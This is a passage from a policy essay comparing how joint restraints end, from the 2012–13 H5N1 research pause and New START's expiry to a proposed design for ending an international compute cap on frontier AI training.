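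The pause became open-ended within a month, when the researchers accepted a recommendation from a World Health Organization meeting to continue it until the relevant authorities had clarified the safety and security conditions for the work. By October, authorities in some countries had done so. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, argued that it was unreasonable to wait for every country to decide.

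Forty scientists declared the pause over on 23 January 2013, a year after it began. Their two main conditions were that researchers have approval from their government and institution, and that work not restart in countries that had yet to decide on their rules. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported that the second condition still applied to Japan and the United States. Fouchier expected to resume his work within weeks, except for the part funded by the US National Institutes of Health, while Kawaoka had to wait for American rules. According to Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025), these came on 21 February.

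A joint announcement therefore led to a staggered restart. This did little harm, because a laboratory that starts a month late may lose credit for a discovery but doesn't put its country's security at risk. Secret preparation was also less of a threat than in 1961, because a team that had restarted early would have had trouble publishing its results without revealing when it did the work.

The people who wanted to resume also decided when they could, which was the weakness of this ending. The biologist Richard Ebright called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who supported the research, thought the pause had not settled how to share dangerous details safely.

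In October 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories, the US government stopped funding similar research on influenza, SARS and MERS until it had adopted a new policy. Epstein describes a process that included two international symposia and a commissioned analysis of risks and benefits. The health department issued its new framework in December 2017. This pause lasted three times as long as the earlier one and had a more demanding condition for ending, although agency heads could exempt urgent work.

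### The expiry of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe those limits for another year if the United States did too. On the day the treaty expired, Donald Trump called for a new, modernised treaty instead of an extension. The following week, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

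A promise like Lavrov's comes with no inspections or notice period, much like the test moratorium after 1959. Either country can now prepare to deploy more warheads without breaking any rule. A treaty that allowed repeated short extensions would have given negotiators more time, but it would not have restored the inspections Russia had already suspended.

### A plan for ending an AI agreement

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how governments should end a treaty that caps the compute used to train an AI system. The objective is to reduce the dangers of AI without permanently giving up its benefits. The paper assumes that NATO's members and China sign, that other states have some ability to build frontier AI, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. Under these assumptions, governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

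A government might want to leave because the agreement has achieved its purpose, or it might want to leave before then. Finke wants a design that makes the first kind of exit more likely and the second less likely. Existing treaties offer little help with this. The paper surveys agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and finds that none states what achievement would end it. Most of their exit clauses deal with a state that wants to leave early.

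Finke judges possible conditions for raising the cap by four criteria. The most important is whether a condition tracks the real danger. The other three are whether it leaves governments enough freedom, whether everyone can verify it, and whether it has worked before. A fixed date is easy to verify but tracks the danger poorly, while progress in safety research tracks it better but is harder to measure.

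The paper recommends the following arrangement.

1. The cap lasts five years, during which the signatories set up a new organisation.
2. The organisation proposes conditions for raising the cap. These must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society.
3. The signatories decide whether to accept the conditions. If unanimity seems too unlikely, the treaty could let a chosen group of them decide.
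4. If they cannot agree within five years, they may agree to extend the treaty by two years, or end it.
5. A state may withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice.

The division of labour in the second and third steps avoids the main weakness of the H5N1 ending, since developers would not judge their own readiness. It also keeps governments from handing the decision to experts who may weigh the risks differently.

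The fourth step is more doubtful. An extension requires agreement, so a government that wants to race can reject every proposal and wait for the treaty to lapse. If the cap instead stayed in place until the parties agreed to raise it, waiting would not end the restraint. But a country that benefits from the cap could then block any change, and frustrated rivals might withdraw.

The notice period has a similar gap. Finke set it at four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so signatories could respond if an outsider began building one. But a signatory that plans to leave can prepare before it gives notice. If it has spent a year on a data centre and nearly finished it by then, its rivals have only four months to build their own.

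### Four ways to stop

| The restraint ends | What recommends it | The failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| On a date | Everyone knows when | A race that begins on schedule, safe or not |
| When AI meets a safety standard | It responds to the danger | Pressure to pass a weak test, or to dispute a good one |
| By vote | Governments can weigh new evidence | Lobbying, vetoes and walkouts |
| In stages | Moving early gains less | Small steps that add up to a large one |

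A fixed date works better as a deadline for deciding whether to continue joint restraint than as an automatic end to it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, required its members to decide after 25 years whether to continue it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. That was easier than extending an AI pause would be, because few members were waiting for the treaty to end so that they could build nuclear weapons.

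A treaty that ends once a safety standard is met needs a reliable test of that standard. Finke describes a safeguard against misuse that no tester defeated on all ten test cases in about 3,000 hours of attempts. When its makers opened it to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have ended too soon. Counting accidents is also unreliable, because a party that wanted to keep the cap could cause some, and a good record with limited systems is weak evidence that more capable ones are safe.

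The voting rule determines whether joint restraint is more likely to end too early or too late. If any one government can end it, the unilateralist's curse makes an early end more likely. If all must agree to lift it, one mistaken veto can keep it in place too long. A majority vote reduces both risks, but a great power that loses the vote may leave the agreement.

Relaxing limits gradually reduces what anyone can gain by starting early. Suppose governments eventually want to raise the compute cap 100-fold. Raising it in a single step would reward whoever had secretly built the largest data centre. If governments instead raise it in four steps of about 3.2-fold each, they can test the systems that result from each step before allowing the next.

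The steps are larger than they look if algorithms keep improving. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example, raising the cap 3.2-fold each year has the effect of a nearly tenfold increase. Governments would have to lower the cap each year just to hold capabilities steady, so they should base each step on tests of what the latest systems can do.
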